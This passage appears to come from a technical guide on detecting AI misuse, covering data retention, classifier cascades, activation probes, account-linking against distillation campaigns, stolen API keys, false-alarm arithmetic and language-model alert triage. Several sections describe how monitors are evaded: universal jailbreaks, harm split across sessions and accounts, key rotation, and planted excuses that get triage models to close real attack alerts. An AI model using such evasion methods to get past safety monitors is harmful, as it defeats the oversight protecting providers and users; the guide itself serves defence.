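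The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these duties to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for such systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Companies should check the amended Act for the date that applies to them.

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, by contrast, allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. The shop can justify keeping messages to investigate fraud, but it needs a reason for the period it chooses and can't keep them forever in case they turn out to be useful.

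US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI therefore keeps images that its classifiers flag as possible examples, even from customers with zero data retention (ZDR), and has people review them.

A court can also order a company to stop deleting data. In May 2025, a US judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had deleted themselves. The obligation to preserve new outputs ended that September. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), whose text it had never stored.

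### What each arrangement lets investigators do

The arrangements on offer differ in what investigators can look up after an attack.

| Arrangement | What investigators can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps all text for 30 days | Search for a newly learned method, compare accounts and read what the attacker wrote | See anything older, unless someone suspended deletion |
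| The provider keeps flagged text only | Study the attacks that its classifiers noticed | Find the attacks that its classifiers missed |
| The provider keeps scores and metadata only | Count requests, date the activity and find unusual patterns of use | Search for wording or run a new classifier on old messages |
| The customer keeps the text and the provider's software scans it | Search and read the customer's own traffic for as long as the customer keeps it | Let the provider's staff read the text, unless the customer shares it |

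In the refund attack, the fraudulent request scored far below the classifier's blocking threshold. If the day's other fraudulent requests did too, a provider that kept only flagged text would have none of the 8,640. Keeping only flagged text protects privacy well, but it works worst against new attack methods, which investigators most need to study.

Scores and metadata would be more useful here because they would show when the requests began and whether they came from a few accounts or many. The shop could match those times to its refund records. But they would not contain the hidden text that made the attack work, so engineers would have to guess what to fix.

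Customers who store the data themselves keep the evidence but take on more work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that a company using EFS has to staff the alert queue itself. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that ZDR likewise moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. Gogia adds that PSP detects misuse but does not replace a company's own forensic records.

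EFS also makes it harder for the provider to study new attacks. Anthropic wanted to keep text partly to research jailbreaks, but under EFS its researchers learn about a new one from the customer's report. A busy security team may confirm that an attack happened without describing how it worked. The provider's software could still search each customer's storage for an attack method, but only after someone has identified it. If the customer is the attacker, or an attacker controls the customer's cloud account, the attacker can also control the evidence. Screening customers for eligibility reduces the first risk, and copying the records to a separate account reduces the second.

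The shop can set its own rules for storing and reading prompts whatever its provider does, and it should not treat the provider's logs as an archive. OpenAI, for example, keeps records in its compliance-log service for 30 days, so customers who want them for longer must download them continuously.

The shop could reasonably delete the text of messages after 30 days and keep the metadata (times, accounts, scores and refund amounts) for a year. At an assumed 1 KB per request, a year of metadata comes to 365 GB, which would cost about $11 a month to store at 3 cents per gigabyte. A few named employees could open stored messages in response to an alert or a complaint, and each access would be recorded in a log they could not change. If the shop discovered a fraud that had begun four months earlier, the attacker's first messages would be gone, but the shop could still use the metadata to work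 out which accounts had received the money.

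## Recognising an attack in progress

Each of the attacker's 8,640 daily refund requests looks like an ordinary complaint by itself, but together they form a pattern that honest customers would be very unlikely to produce. Detectors differ mainly in how much they examine at once, and this largely determines which attacks they find and how soon.

| What the detector examines | What it catches | What it misses | Rough delay | Main cost |
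|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request or response | Openly harmful requests and known attack wording | Harm split into innocent-looking pieces | Up to a few seconds | Running a classifier on every message |
| The model's internal states | Harmful work as the model produces it | Subjects outside the detector's training | Under a second | Training a detector for each model, and extra hardware |
| A conversation | Requests that only look harmful in context | Work spread over several conversations | A few messages | Processing long histories |
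| An account | Repeated attempts and gradual escalation | Attackers who use many accounts, or someone else's | Minutes to days | Stored history and investigators' time |
| Many accounts together | Coordinated campaigns | Small operations, and traffic at other providers | Hours to weeks | Storing and comparing large amounts of traffic |
| Tools, keys and cloud systems | False refunds, strange programs and unusual use of a key | Attacks that only extract text | Seconds to a day | Connecting records from several systems |

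### One message at a time

A classifier that reads a single message can block it before it does any harm, and general-purpose language models do this fairly well. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 1,000 harmful requests about hacking techniques and 750 harmless security questions. At the more sensitive of two settings, the models flagged 75 to 77% of the harmful requests and 2 to 3% of the harmless questions.

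Sometimes individual messages don't contain evidence of an attack. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, and these characters talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio advertised the service as fully human. According to Anthropic, the instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor how the studio made money was visible in any exchange. A better message classifier would therefore have had no additional evidence to use.

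A user's intentions can be just as hard to see. Anthropic also describes two researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins for state research programmes, with stated medical aims. The company's biological classifier let most of the work through by design, because it targets known weapons and the same research could lead to a medicine or a poison. Anthropic eventually banned both accounts for using Claude from a country where it is not offered.

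### A cheap check before an expensive one

Having a large model read every message carefully would be slow and expensive, so providers put a cheaper classifier in front of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes such a system for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. It works roughly like this:

1. A fast topical classifier checks whether a message concerns one of these subjects. This is easier than judging whether the message is harmful.
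2. If no topical classifier flags the message, it goes no further. If any of them does, the system sends it to a safety reasoner, a language model trained to apply OpenAI's policy.
3. The safety reasoner works out which category of threat, if any, the model's response belongs to, and blocks the response if the category is high-risk.
4. In higher-risk uses of Sol and Terra, two of the three GPT-5.6 models, other classifiers read the model's internal states as it writes. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines it. The system then either blocks the answer or resumes sending it.
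5. An account that reaches certain risk thresholds may go to a deeper automated review, and in some cases to a person.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the company's next flagship model.

Suppose the fast check uses 1 unit of compute per message, the careful check uses 100, and the fast check sends 2% of messages to the careful one. The average is then 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units per message, compared with 100 for checking every message carefully. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, cites work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues in which a similar combination kept most of the careful classifier's performance while using little more compute than the fast one.

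The careful check cannot catch an attack that the fast one lets through. If the fast check flags 97% of attacks for the careful one, which recognises 90% of those, the system catches 0.97 × 0.90, or about 87%. The fast check should therefore flag doubtful cases.

OpenAI measured the GPT-5.6 system's recall (the share of real attacks that it flags). The test set was deliberately hard, with borderline cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to identify, and synthetic examples. Overall recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. OpenAI didn't publish a false positive rate (the share of harmless requests that a detector flags) with these figures, so we can't tell from these results how many honest users the system interrupted.

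The system can flag either the user's prompt or the model's answer. For cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% on prompts and 79.8% on answers. If these figures cover the same cases and the two checks failed independently, both would miss about 5% of attacks (0.251 × 0.202). The system missed 19.4%, which suggests that requests that get past one check usually get past the other. Adding more checks of the same kind may therefore help less than expected.

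OpenAI again rates Astra's safety reasoner as comparable to the one it used for GPT-5.5. *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates measure how often the model itself refuses, so they can't be compared with the monitor's 80.6%.

OpenAI also tested the GPT-5.6 safeguards against a universal jailbreak, which works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. The best one its automated attackers found let Sol complete 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off. The safeguards cut this to 10.0%, and later changes cut it to zero for that attack. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Unlike real attackers, its testers could read the safety reasoner's thinking and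 see the classifiers' outputs as they worked, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

None of this would protect the shop. A complaint about a broken parcel has nothing to do with biology or hacking, so the topical classifier would let it through at the first step.

### Reading the model's internal states

As a language model processes each token, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. The model computes them anyway, so the probe can give a new score at every token with little extra computation. Probes may also be better at detecting disguised requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites a finding by Youstra and colleagues that probes were a stronger defence than language models against attacks written in cipher, perhaps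 because the attacked model has to decode the message to answer it.

In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI described a probe that detects cyber misuse of the company's model, Beam. At each token, the probe takes 5,120 numbers from one of Beam's layers and condenses them to 64. A small recurrent network combines these with a running memory of the conversation and produces a score between 0 and 1. The probe has about 350,000 adjustable parameters, far fewer than a typical language model has.

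The team trained the probe on 52,387 conversations from real deployments, outside suppliers and an automated attacker. A language model divided the conversations into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation, and labelled over a million of them harmful or harmless. Labelling each chunk lets the probe learn where in a conversation the harm occurs. When training and scoring the probe, the team left out chunks that the labelling process couldn't settle, so the results exclude some of the most ambiguous cases, which are probably also the hardest.

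The team set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a calibration set. On new conversations, the probe flagged 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, flagged 72.7%. With a stricter limit of 1%, the probe flagged 65.0% and Kimi K3 flagged 27.7%. Recall, the share of harmful chunks flagged, therefore means little unless we know how many false alarms the operator accepted.

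The probe is only slightly better than Kimi K3 at detecting whether a conversation contains any harm. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 94.1% of harmful conversations and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. The probe's main advantage is in finding the harmful part, which matters to a provider that wants to interrupt an attack and leave the rest of the conversation alone.

Even so, many of the probe's alerts came late. Of the 2,828 harmful conversations, it raised its first alert before or during the first harmful chunk in 1,865 (66%), later than that in 795 (28%), and not at all in 168 (6%).

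To measure the overhead, the team ran Beam on four graphics processors with 64 simultaneous users, sending each token only after the probe had scored it. Running the probe on one of the four processors cut output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor reduced the loss to 0.6%, but this meant 25% more processors, at least in a test of this size.

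A company that rents its model from a provider normally can't see the activations, so the shop could not run such a probe itself. Probes also don't transfer easily. Reflection AI's probe works on one model and one kind of misuse, and OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model.

### Replaying successful attacks

Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe on attacks that had already worked against Beam. Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, had succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts. The team replayed the successful attacks and counted each one as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the model's response. By that count, the success rate fell to 0.56%.

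The condition matters because a flag on the last word of an answer only helps if the attacker hasn't yet received the rest. A provider could hold back every answer until the probe has scored all of it, but users would have to wait. If the provider instead sends each word as soon as the probe has scored it, an attacker may have most of the answer before the alert. Most of the probe's detections came before the answer began, so such a service would probably do only somewhat worse than 0.56%. For agents, the provider must also hold back tool calls, since an alert can't undo a command that has already deleted a database.

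The replay also favours the defender because Shade attacked Beam without the probe and never had to get around it, whereas a real attacker can change tactics after being blocked. The recorded attacks covered 88 harmful behaviours, and Shade succeeded at least once on 77 of them. The probe failed to flag at least one success on 16 of those 77. An attacker who found one of those gaps could keep using it.

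### Conversations and accounts

In one of the study's synthetic test conversations, a user told an AI agent they were resuming a routine job to close down a billing system, and asked it to list what they were going to wipe. In the next message, the user told the agent to overwrite a financial ledger so that nobody could recover the contents. The probe flagged that message and the agent's compliance. Kimi K3 flagged neither, although it had the earlier messages too.

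Long conversations are harder to monitor. In the study, both probes and text classifiers became less accurate as the preceding text grew longer. Rereading the whole conversation after each message also takes a lot of computation. Over 50 equally long messages, a classifier that does this processes about 25 times as much text as the conversation contains. Reflection AI's probe avoids rereading by keeping its memory from one message to the next.

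An attacker can also start a new conversation. OpenAI warns that a user can assemble a harmful operation from permitted steps spread over several sessions, accounts and products. For users it considers high-risk, OpenAI has widened the context that its monitors examine, and the model refuses more borderline requests. This focuses monitoring where it is most likely to catch an attack, but only after something has made the account look suspicious. An attacker may not raise suspicion at first if they use a new account, which has no record of misuse, or a stolen one, which may have a very good record.

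*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, looking for signs that distinguish the most dangerous ones. It lists the hacking techniques each account used and scores each account's risk from 0 to 100. The number of techniques was only weakly correlated with risk (0.27). The strongest marker of high risk was lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group.

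An espionage group that scored the maximum of 100 used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did. It stood out because its AI agent chained together reconnaissance, break-in and theft largely by itself. A monitor that only adds up suspicious requests would have ranked this group too low, so monitors should also look for sequences of actions that lead into a live network.

All 832 accounts were already known to be malicious, and the risk score partly reflects the kinds of behaviour it was used to study. The results help investigators decide which suspects to look at first, but they don't show how well these signs separate attackers from the many security professionals who do similar work legally.

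When a shop serves its customers with an OpenAI model, OpenAI may not be able to tell which customer sent a request. OpenAI therefore lets businesses attach a safety identifier for the end user to each request. If one customer tries to misuse the model, OpenAI can then act against that person without cutting off the shop.

### Many accounts together

The distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 spread more than 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Similarities between the accounts exposed the campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, apparently to spread the load and avoid detection. Anthropic then used request metadata to trace the activity to particular researchers at DeepSeek.

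Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types that reached Claude by several routes, which made them harder to link to one another. Anthropic identified the company from metadata that matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was the largest of the three, at over 13 million exchanges, and the only one Anthropic caught while it was still active. Anthropic traced it through metadata and technical infrastructure, then found that its timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. Because MiniMax had not yet released the model it was training, Anthropic could follow the campaign from data collection to launch.

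Software can find such groups by linking accounts that share something unusual, such as a payment card, a network address or a long passage of identical prompt text. Comparing 24,000 accounts pair by pair would take about 288 million comparisons, so it is quicker to group them by each feature and look for large groups. A single shared feature is weak evidence, because colleagues may use the same card and office network. But coincidence is unlikely if hundreds of accounts share a card, use the same prompt template and start work in the same minute.

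Attackers can obscure these patterns. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place.

Between May and July 2026, Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges in a later campaign that it attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, more than nine times the total for the three February cases. At its peak, the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. The operators added a fixed prompt to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning, so a search for that prompt could link accounts that had nothing else in common.

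After recognising the campaign, Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts so that it can act against all of them together. The counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, and it has an interest in the matter because it competes with the accused laboratories and campaigns for chip export controls.

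Before a larger attack, one laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory built its campaign on the techniques that worked. A provider that watches for bursts of varied, failed attempts could detect this kind of testing before the main attack begins.

### The stolen key

Anthropic does not say in its September report what exposed the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates who used a stolen key for roughly three weeks. Several signals might have revealed them sooner.

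The requests' source address could have raised an alert on the first day. A business usually calls its provider from a few servers, so a call from anywhere else deserves attention. The provider is best placed to notice, because a thief who calls it directly bypasses the owner's gateway. In this case, however, the thieves took the company's keys from its software vendors, so a list of normal addresses would have had to include the vendors' servers. Checking addresses would also miss a thief who sent requests from a machine on that list.

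The content of the requests is harder to disguise. Every genuine request from the shop's assistant begins with the shop's standing instructions, and nearly all the requests are about parcels, returns and payments. If someone uses the same key to send requests without those instructions, asking for help to break into a retail chain, the provider has good reason to phone the shop. This check works even if the thief uses a familiar address, but it is less useful for a software company whose engineers use one key for all sorts of work.

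An alert on tokens or spending could reveal a stolen key when an alert on the number of requests would not. Suppose a thief's agent makes 5,000 calls a day with the shop's key, at 50,000 tokens each. That adds only 0.5% to the shop's daily requests, but its 250 million tokens add 12.5% to the normal daily total of two billion.

Comparing the provider's bill with the gateway's records each night would reveal the theft within about a day, even if the thief had copied the shop's style perfectly. Where vendors hold the keys, the comparison would need the vendors' records too.

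Thieves can weaken some of these signals. A French-speaking hacktivist in the same report used software to rotate between stolen keys and blend in with the owners' traffic, and the campaign ran for a month. Spreading the work over 20 keys would cut the extra tokens on each key to a twentieth, which could hide them in normal variation. The requests would still have unusual content, and the bills wouldn't match the owners' records.

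A nightly check would have been far better than a three-week delay, but it may still be too slow to prevent serious harm. In another ShinyHunters intrusion, the attackers used one stolen developer token to gain full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Detecting the theft itself is better. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, an alert when the gateway started running command shells could have let the owner cancel the keys before anyone used them.

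### Which refund signal comes first

Suppose the refund attacker rotates between 46 accounts and sends all the money to one card, while the shop's honest customers receive about 120 refunds an hour. The shop could set up four alerts alongside its existing message classifier. The table shows when each would first go off and how much the shop would have lost by then, with the attack running at its original speed and at a slower one.

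| Signal | One false refund every 10 seconds | One false refund every 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier score on the message | Never | Never |
| Three accounts send refunds to the same card | 20 seconds, $150 | 20 minutes, $150 |
| More than 25 refunds in any five minutes | About 2.5 minutes, $800 | Probably never |
| One account receives a third refund in a day | About 15 minutes, $4,650 | About 15 hours, $4,650 |
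| Nightly comparison with the courier's damage reports | Up to a day, up to $432,000 | Up to a day, up to $7,200 |

The shared card gives the earliest warning, but the attacker can avoid this by using a different card for each account. The first sign of the fast attack is then the total number of refunds. Honest customers receive about ten refunds in five minutes, so about 16 false ones would push the total past the limit.

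The slower attack adds only six refunds an hour to the usual 120, an increase the shop would struggle to distinguish from an ordinary bad day. The limit on each account works at either speed, because the attacker's 93rd refund is always the first account's third. The attacker could stay under the limit by opening a new account for every refund. The shop could respond by counting refunds to accounts less than a week old, since such refunds should be rare among honest customers.

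All four alerts use data the shop already has, such as payment records and courier reports. However, the shop can't tell from the alerts why the numbers have changed. For example, a lorry-load of broken parcels could also push refunds past 25 in five minutes.

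## Telling real attacks from false alarms

The shop's staff have to work out which alerts point to a real attack. Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can raise far more false alarms than real ones, because almost all the traffic it examines is harmless.

### Why accurate detectors raise so many false alarms

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates the base-rate fallacy with a medical test. The test is right for 99% of both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because among 10,000 people the test comes back positive for the one sick person and about 100 healthy ones. People commit the fallacy when they forget how rare the disease is and treat a positive result as nearly conclusive.

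The same arithmetic applies to attacks. The base rate is the share of requests that are hostile, and precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a study of phishing websites, gives the formula that connects them:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose that 100 of the shop's 1,000,000 daily requests are hostile, a base rate of 0.01%. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, assumes the same rate for a simulated AI provider, at the bottom of a plausible range that runs up to 5%. Lee knows of no public dataset that would settle the true figure. If the shop's detector has a recall of 90%, it flags 90 of the 100 hostile requests, and the rest depends on the false positive rate:

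| False positive rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Staff time at five minutes an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | 90 | About 100 | 47% | 16 hours |
| 0.001% | 90 | About 10 | 90% | 8 hours |

Better recall barely improves precision. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, catching all 100 attacks would raise precision from 8% to only 9%. Axelsson reached the same conclusion for a computer network with two intrusions a day among a million audit records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

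Precision also changes from day to day. If an attacker sent 8,640 requests of a kind the detector recognises, precision at the 0.1% rate would rise to about 89%. When alerts suddenly increase, each one is therefore more likely to be a real attack, unless the increase has a harmless explanation.

Checking fewer things can improve precision without a better detector. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that limiting checks to high-value decisions can raise the base rate. The shop's honest customers receive about 2,880 refunds a day. If all 100 hostile requests aim for a refund and the shop checks only refunds, the base rate rises from 0.01% to more than 3%. Even at a 1% false positive rate, the detector would then raise 90 real alerts and about 29 false ones, a precision of 76%. However, the shop would miss attackers who wanted something other than a refund, and the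 false positive rate might be higher for refunds than for ordinary traffic because honest and fraudulent complaints look alike.

### Grouping by account

A weak detector can still catch an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose each hostile request has only a 5% chance of raising a flag, and one account sends 100 of them. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one flag is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

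Harmless accounts collect flags too, however. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an honest account that sends 100 requests has a 9.5% chance of at least one. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and one of these accounts belongs to the attacker. The shop can wait for more flags before it raises an alert:

| Flags needed for an alert | Chance of catching the attacker | Harmless accounts flagged |
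|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | About 950 |
| 2 | 96.3% | About 46 |
| 3 | 88.2% | About 1.5 |

Staff who review each flagged request separately would see about five real flags among 1,000 false ones. If they instead wait until an account has three flags before reviewing it, they would get one or two false alerts a day and have a good chance of finding the attacker.

Waiting for more flags before acting costs money. The attacker sends an average of 20 requests before the first flag and 60 before the third, so if every request won a $50 refund, waiting for the third flag would raise the loss from $1,000 to $3,000. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses the trade-off between acting and waiting as a choice of "waiting-time policies", because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

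The 99.4% figure depends heavily on the independence assumption. An attacker usually repeats a method that works, and a detector that misses it once may miss it every time. Suppose the detector never flags half of all attack methods and flags the other half 10% of the time. The average is still 5% per request, but the chance of catching the attacker within 100 requests falls to about 50%. If it always flags one method in 20 and never flags the rest, the chance is 5%, however many requests the attacker sends. The refund attacker's messages are nearly identical, and the one in the shop's log scored far below the blocking threshold. Another 8,000 like it would barely raise the chance that the classifier flags the attack.

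False flags also come in clusters. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested small models that either close or escalate web requests. One model, Jev, escalated no harmless requests on 11 of 21 hosts but 88% of those on another host, where the client software kept adding a stray pair of brackets to its requests. An account with a quirk like this would reach three flags almost immediately. Staff can fix the problem with one exception, but it should be narrow, since an attacker could exploit a broad one by copying the brackets.

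Heavy use causes a similar problem. An honest customer whose software sends 10,000 requests a day collects about ten false flags daily. Dividing flags by requests corrects for this, but an attacker can lower the ratio by adding harmless requests. Volume alone may not distinguish attackers from heavy users either. In Lee's simulated data, a distillation attacker's account sends about 132 requests a day and a harmless power user's about 125, though the attacker's requests arrive at more regular intervals and vary less in wording. Lee chose these values, so they illustrate the difficulty but do not measure it.

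*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) counts different kinds of evidence instead of repeated flags. Experts first list the components of an attack. For phishing, these might include a fake login form, an email template and instructions for hosting the page. A language model then reads the answers each user has received and marks any components it finds. Ten copies of a login form count once, so a heavy user who repeats a harmless task all day doesn't get closer to triggering an alert. In 336 test scenarios, judging each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while combining a user's sessions caught 75.0%.

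Those scenarios were balanced between attacks and harmless use, which inflates the precision. If half were attacks, the published scores imply a false positive rate of about 3.6%. At that rate, with one attacker among 1,000 accounts, only about 2% of alerts would point to real attacks. The method also misses attacks that no expert has broken down in advance, and Isak and Dressman acknowledge that an attacker can get around it by splitting the work between accounts.

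### When staff stop believing the alarm

Axelsson argued from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships that most operators would have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. No one had yet run such experiments in computer security. He also cited advice from 1948 that a burglar should try an alarm system while the building is in normal use, when guards are accustomed to false alarms. An attacker could accustom the shop to false alarms by setting off harmless alerts for several days before stealing anything.

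*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber monitors the AI agents its employees use, in more than 10,000 sessions a day. Analysts labelled 49% of the alerts false and 34% real. The other 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly Uber's security staff testing its defences. Many of the false alarms came from long sessions in which an agent analysed a large body of code.

The same system had raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks in a benchmark. However, a detector with a 1.1% false positive rate would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, and at Uber's volume it would raise about 110 false alarms a day. Other tests may overstate how often false alarms occur. Alfano and colleagues set their activation probe to flag at most 5% of a set of challenging harmless conversations. At Uber's volume, that rate would produce up to 500 false alarms a day, though ordinary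 sessions would probably cause fewer. Long sessions are more likely to cause false alarms in a probe that scores every token, because each token is another chance to cross the threshold.

At Uber, alerts about exposed passwords and keys soon became too numerous for staff to review by hand. The company added a simple check that looks for text resembling a credential and blocks the prompt before it leaves the employee's machine. Of the 212 different items it flagged, 206 were real credentials. Frequent alerts with a clear answer suit this kind of automation, which leaves analysts more time for the ambiguous ones.

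Ordinary use of AI also adds to the alerts that security teams must review. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports on 16.9 million alerts from corporate security teams, of which about 73,000 came from employees' AI tools and agents. The article classes 94.1% of these as noise and 5.8% as genuine risks, such as a coding agent running with its permission checks switched off. Only 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were real attacks. The number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. The byline names only the publication, not the company whose system produced the figures, so it is hard to judge how representative that company's customers are.

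Large providers face this problem across far more accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million accounts banned between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. The reasons include breaches of its terms and regional restrictions as well as attacks. If a person spent ten minutes on each ban, Anthropic would need about 1,300 reviewers working eight hours every day, so software presumably makes most of these decisions. Even if only 1% of the bans were mistakes, 114,000 accounts would have been wrongly banned.

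### Letting a language model close alerts

A language model can read alerts faster than staff can, so a company might let one close those that look harmless. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) tested what happens to real attacks when a model does this. The study simulated a company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 200 employees and about 415,000 logged events a day. The simulation included 26 types of attack, such as stolen sessions and theft of model weights, along with harmless events that resemble them, such as nightly backups.

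Canale scored each detection method by the share of attacks it found with no more than ten false alarms a day, because analysts can read only a few alerts. Matching events against known bad patterns found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, and it found none within the limit of ten. The best method combined weak signals about linked people, devices and programs, and found 71% of attacks within the limit.

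Canale then let Google's models close alerts freely. False alarms fell from 32.7 a day to about three. But of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, Gemini 4 closed every alert on 12 (31%), and the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite did so on 17 (44%). A team that tracked only false alarms would not have noticed that these attacks had disappeared from the analysts' queue.

Attackers could get more cases closed by writing a plausible excuse into a field they controlled, such as a claim that the operations team had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent fix. An automated attacker with up to eight tries got flash-lite to close 56% of the cases it hadn't already closed. With up to four tries, the attacker got Gemini 4 to close 17%. Pandey and Bhujang's fake notes from the security team worked in much the same way.

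In the final design, a fixed policy limited which alerts the model could close. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 went straight to analysts. The model could close any other alert only if it classified the alert as harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model caused none of the other 25 to be missed. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

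On three new simulated periods, the model erased 4 of the 23 attacks left to it. Across all six periods, it erased 4 of 255 detected attacks, or 1.6%, which is still far better than the free filter. The policy accounts for only part of this result, because Canale had also improved the detection that came before it. In one comparison, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks with the older detection method and 67% with the better one. Even in the first three periods, the model closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

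The system found 88% of attacks of the types used in its tuning, but only 17% of attacks of the types Canale had held out. A filter cannot recover attacks that the detectors missed. The simulation also had about 49 attacks a day in a company of 200 people, so precision would be much lower at a real company, where attacks are rarer.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) show one way models come to dismiss real attacks. They gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, 1,247 alerts and tools for searching the surrounding logs. With each of five standard ways of organising its reasoning, the model dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. When its searches returned nothing, it dismissed at least 88% of them under four of the five. It was treating an empty search as evidence that there was no attack, although it may only have searched in the wrong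 place. Asking it to review its own decisions made it less accurate. In one version, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79.

The team then had one agent propose a verdict, another challenge it and a third decide. The system could close an alert only if it had positive evidence that the activity was harmless or had searched thoroughly enough. Missed attacks fell to 3.1%, while the share of alerts sent to analysts rose to 18.4%, from between 8.5% and 14.0%. Almost all the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning in a single simulated campaign, so the 3.1% may not hold for other attacks. The same rule for closing alerts is sensible for human analysts too.

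### A triage procedure

Staff can handle each alert in five steps: confirm it, group it with related alerts, look for signs that the attack succeeded, estimate the attack's reach, and escalate the alert. Suppose the refund alert has just gone off after 26 refunds in five minutes.

To check whether an alert is a false alarm, an analyst looks for an innocent explanation and checks it against an independent source. For example, if many customers report broken parcels because a lorry-load was damaged, the courier should have a record of the damage. If the log contains a note about a security team test, the analyst should confirm the test with the team directly, because an attacker could have written the note. A lack of earlier complaints against an account is weak evidence that it is innocent if the account is only a day old.

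Next, the analyst groups alerts that share an account, payment card, network address or attachment. Sixteen of the 26 refunds went to the same card, so they become one case. The other ten are probably ordinary complaints. If alerts aren't grouped, several people may investigate the same attack without knowing it. In Canale's simulation, each detected attack produced an average of 4.3 separate files for analysts.

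The analyst then checks whether the attack worked. *Why I'm Not Sold on Machine Learning in Autonomous Security*, a blog post by the security company ForAllSecure, distinguishes attacks, which may fail, from intrusions, which succeed, and recommends spending limited staff time on intrusions. For a jailbreak, the analyst has to read the model's answer as well as the prompt. For the refunds, the payment records show that $800 has left the shop's account. Failed attempts can wait, but staff should keep them on file.

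The analyst estimates the attack's reach by searching for the card and the attachment in older records and in accounts that have not triggered an alert. The search should cover what the attacker could have accessed as well as what they took. If the assistant can look up any customer's order, the attacker may have been able to read other customers' addresses. The analyst also calculates how fast the damage is growing, which in this case is $300 a minute.

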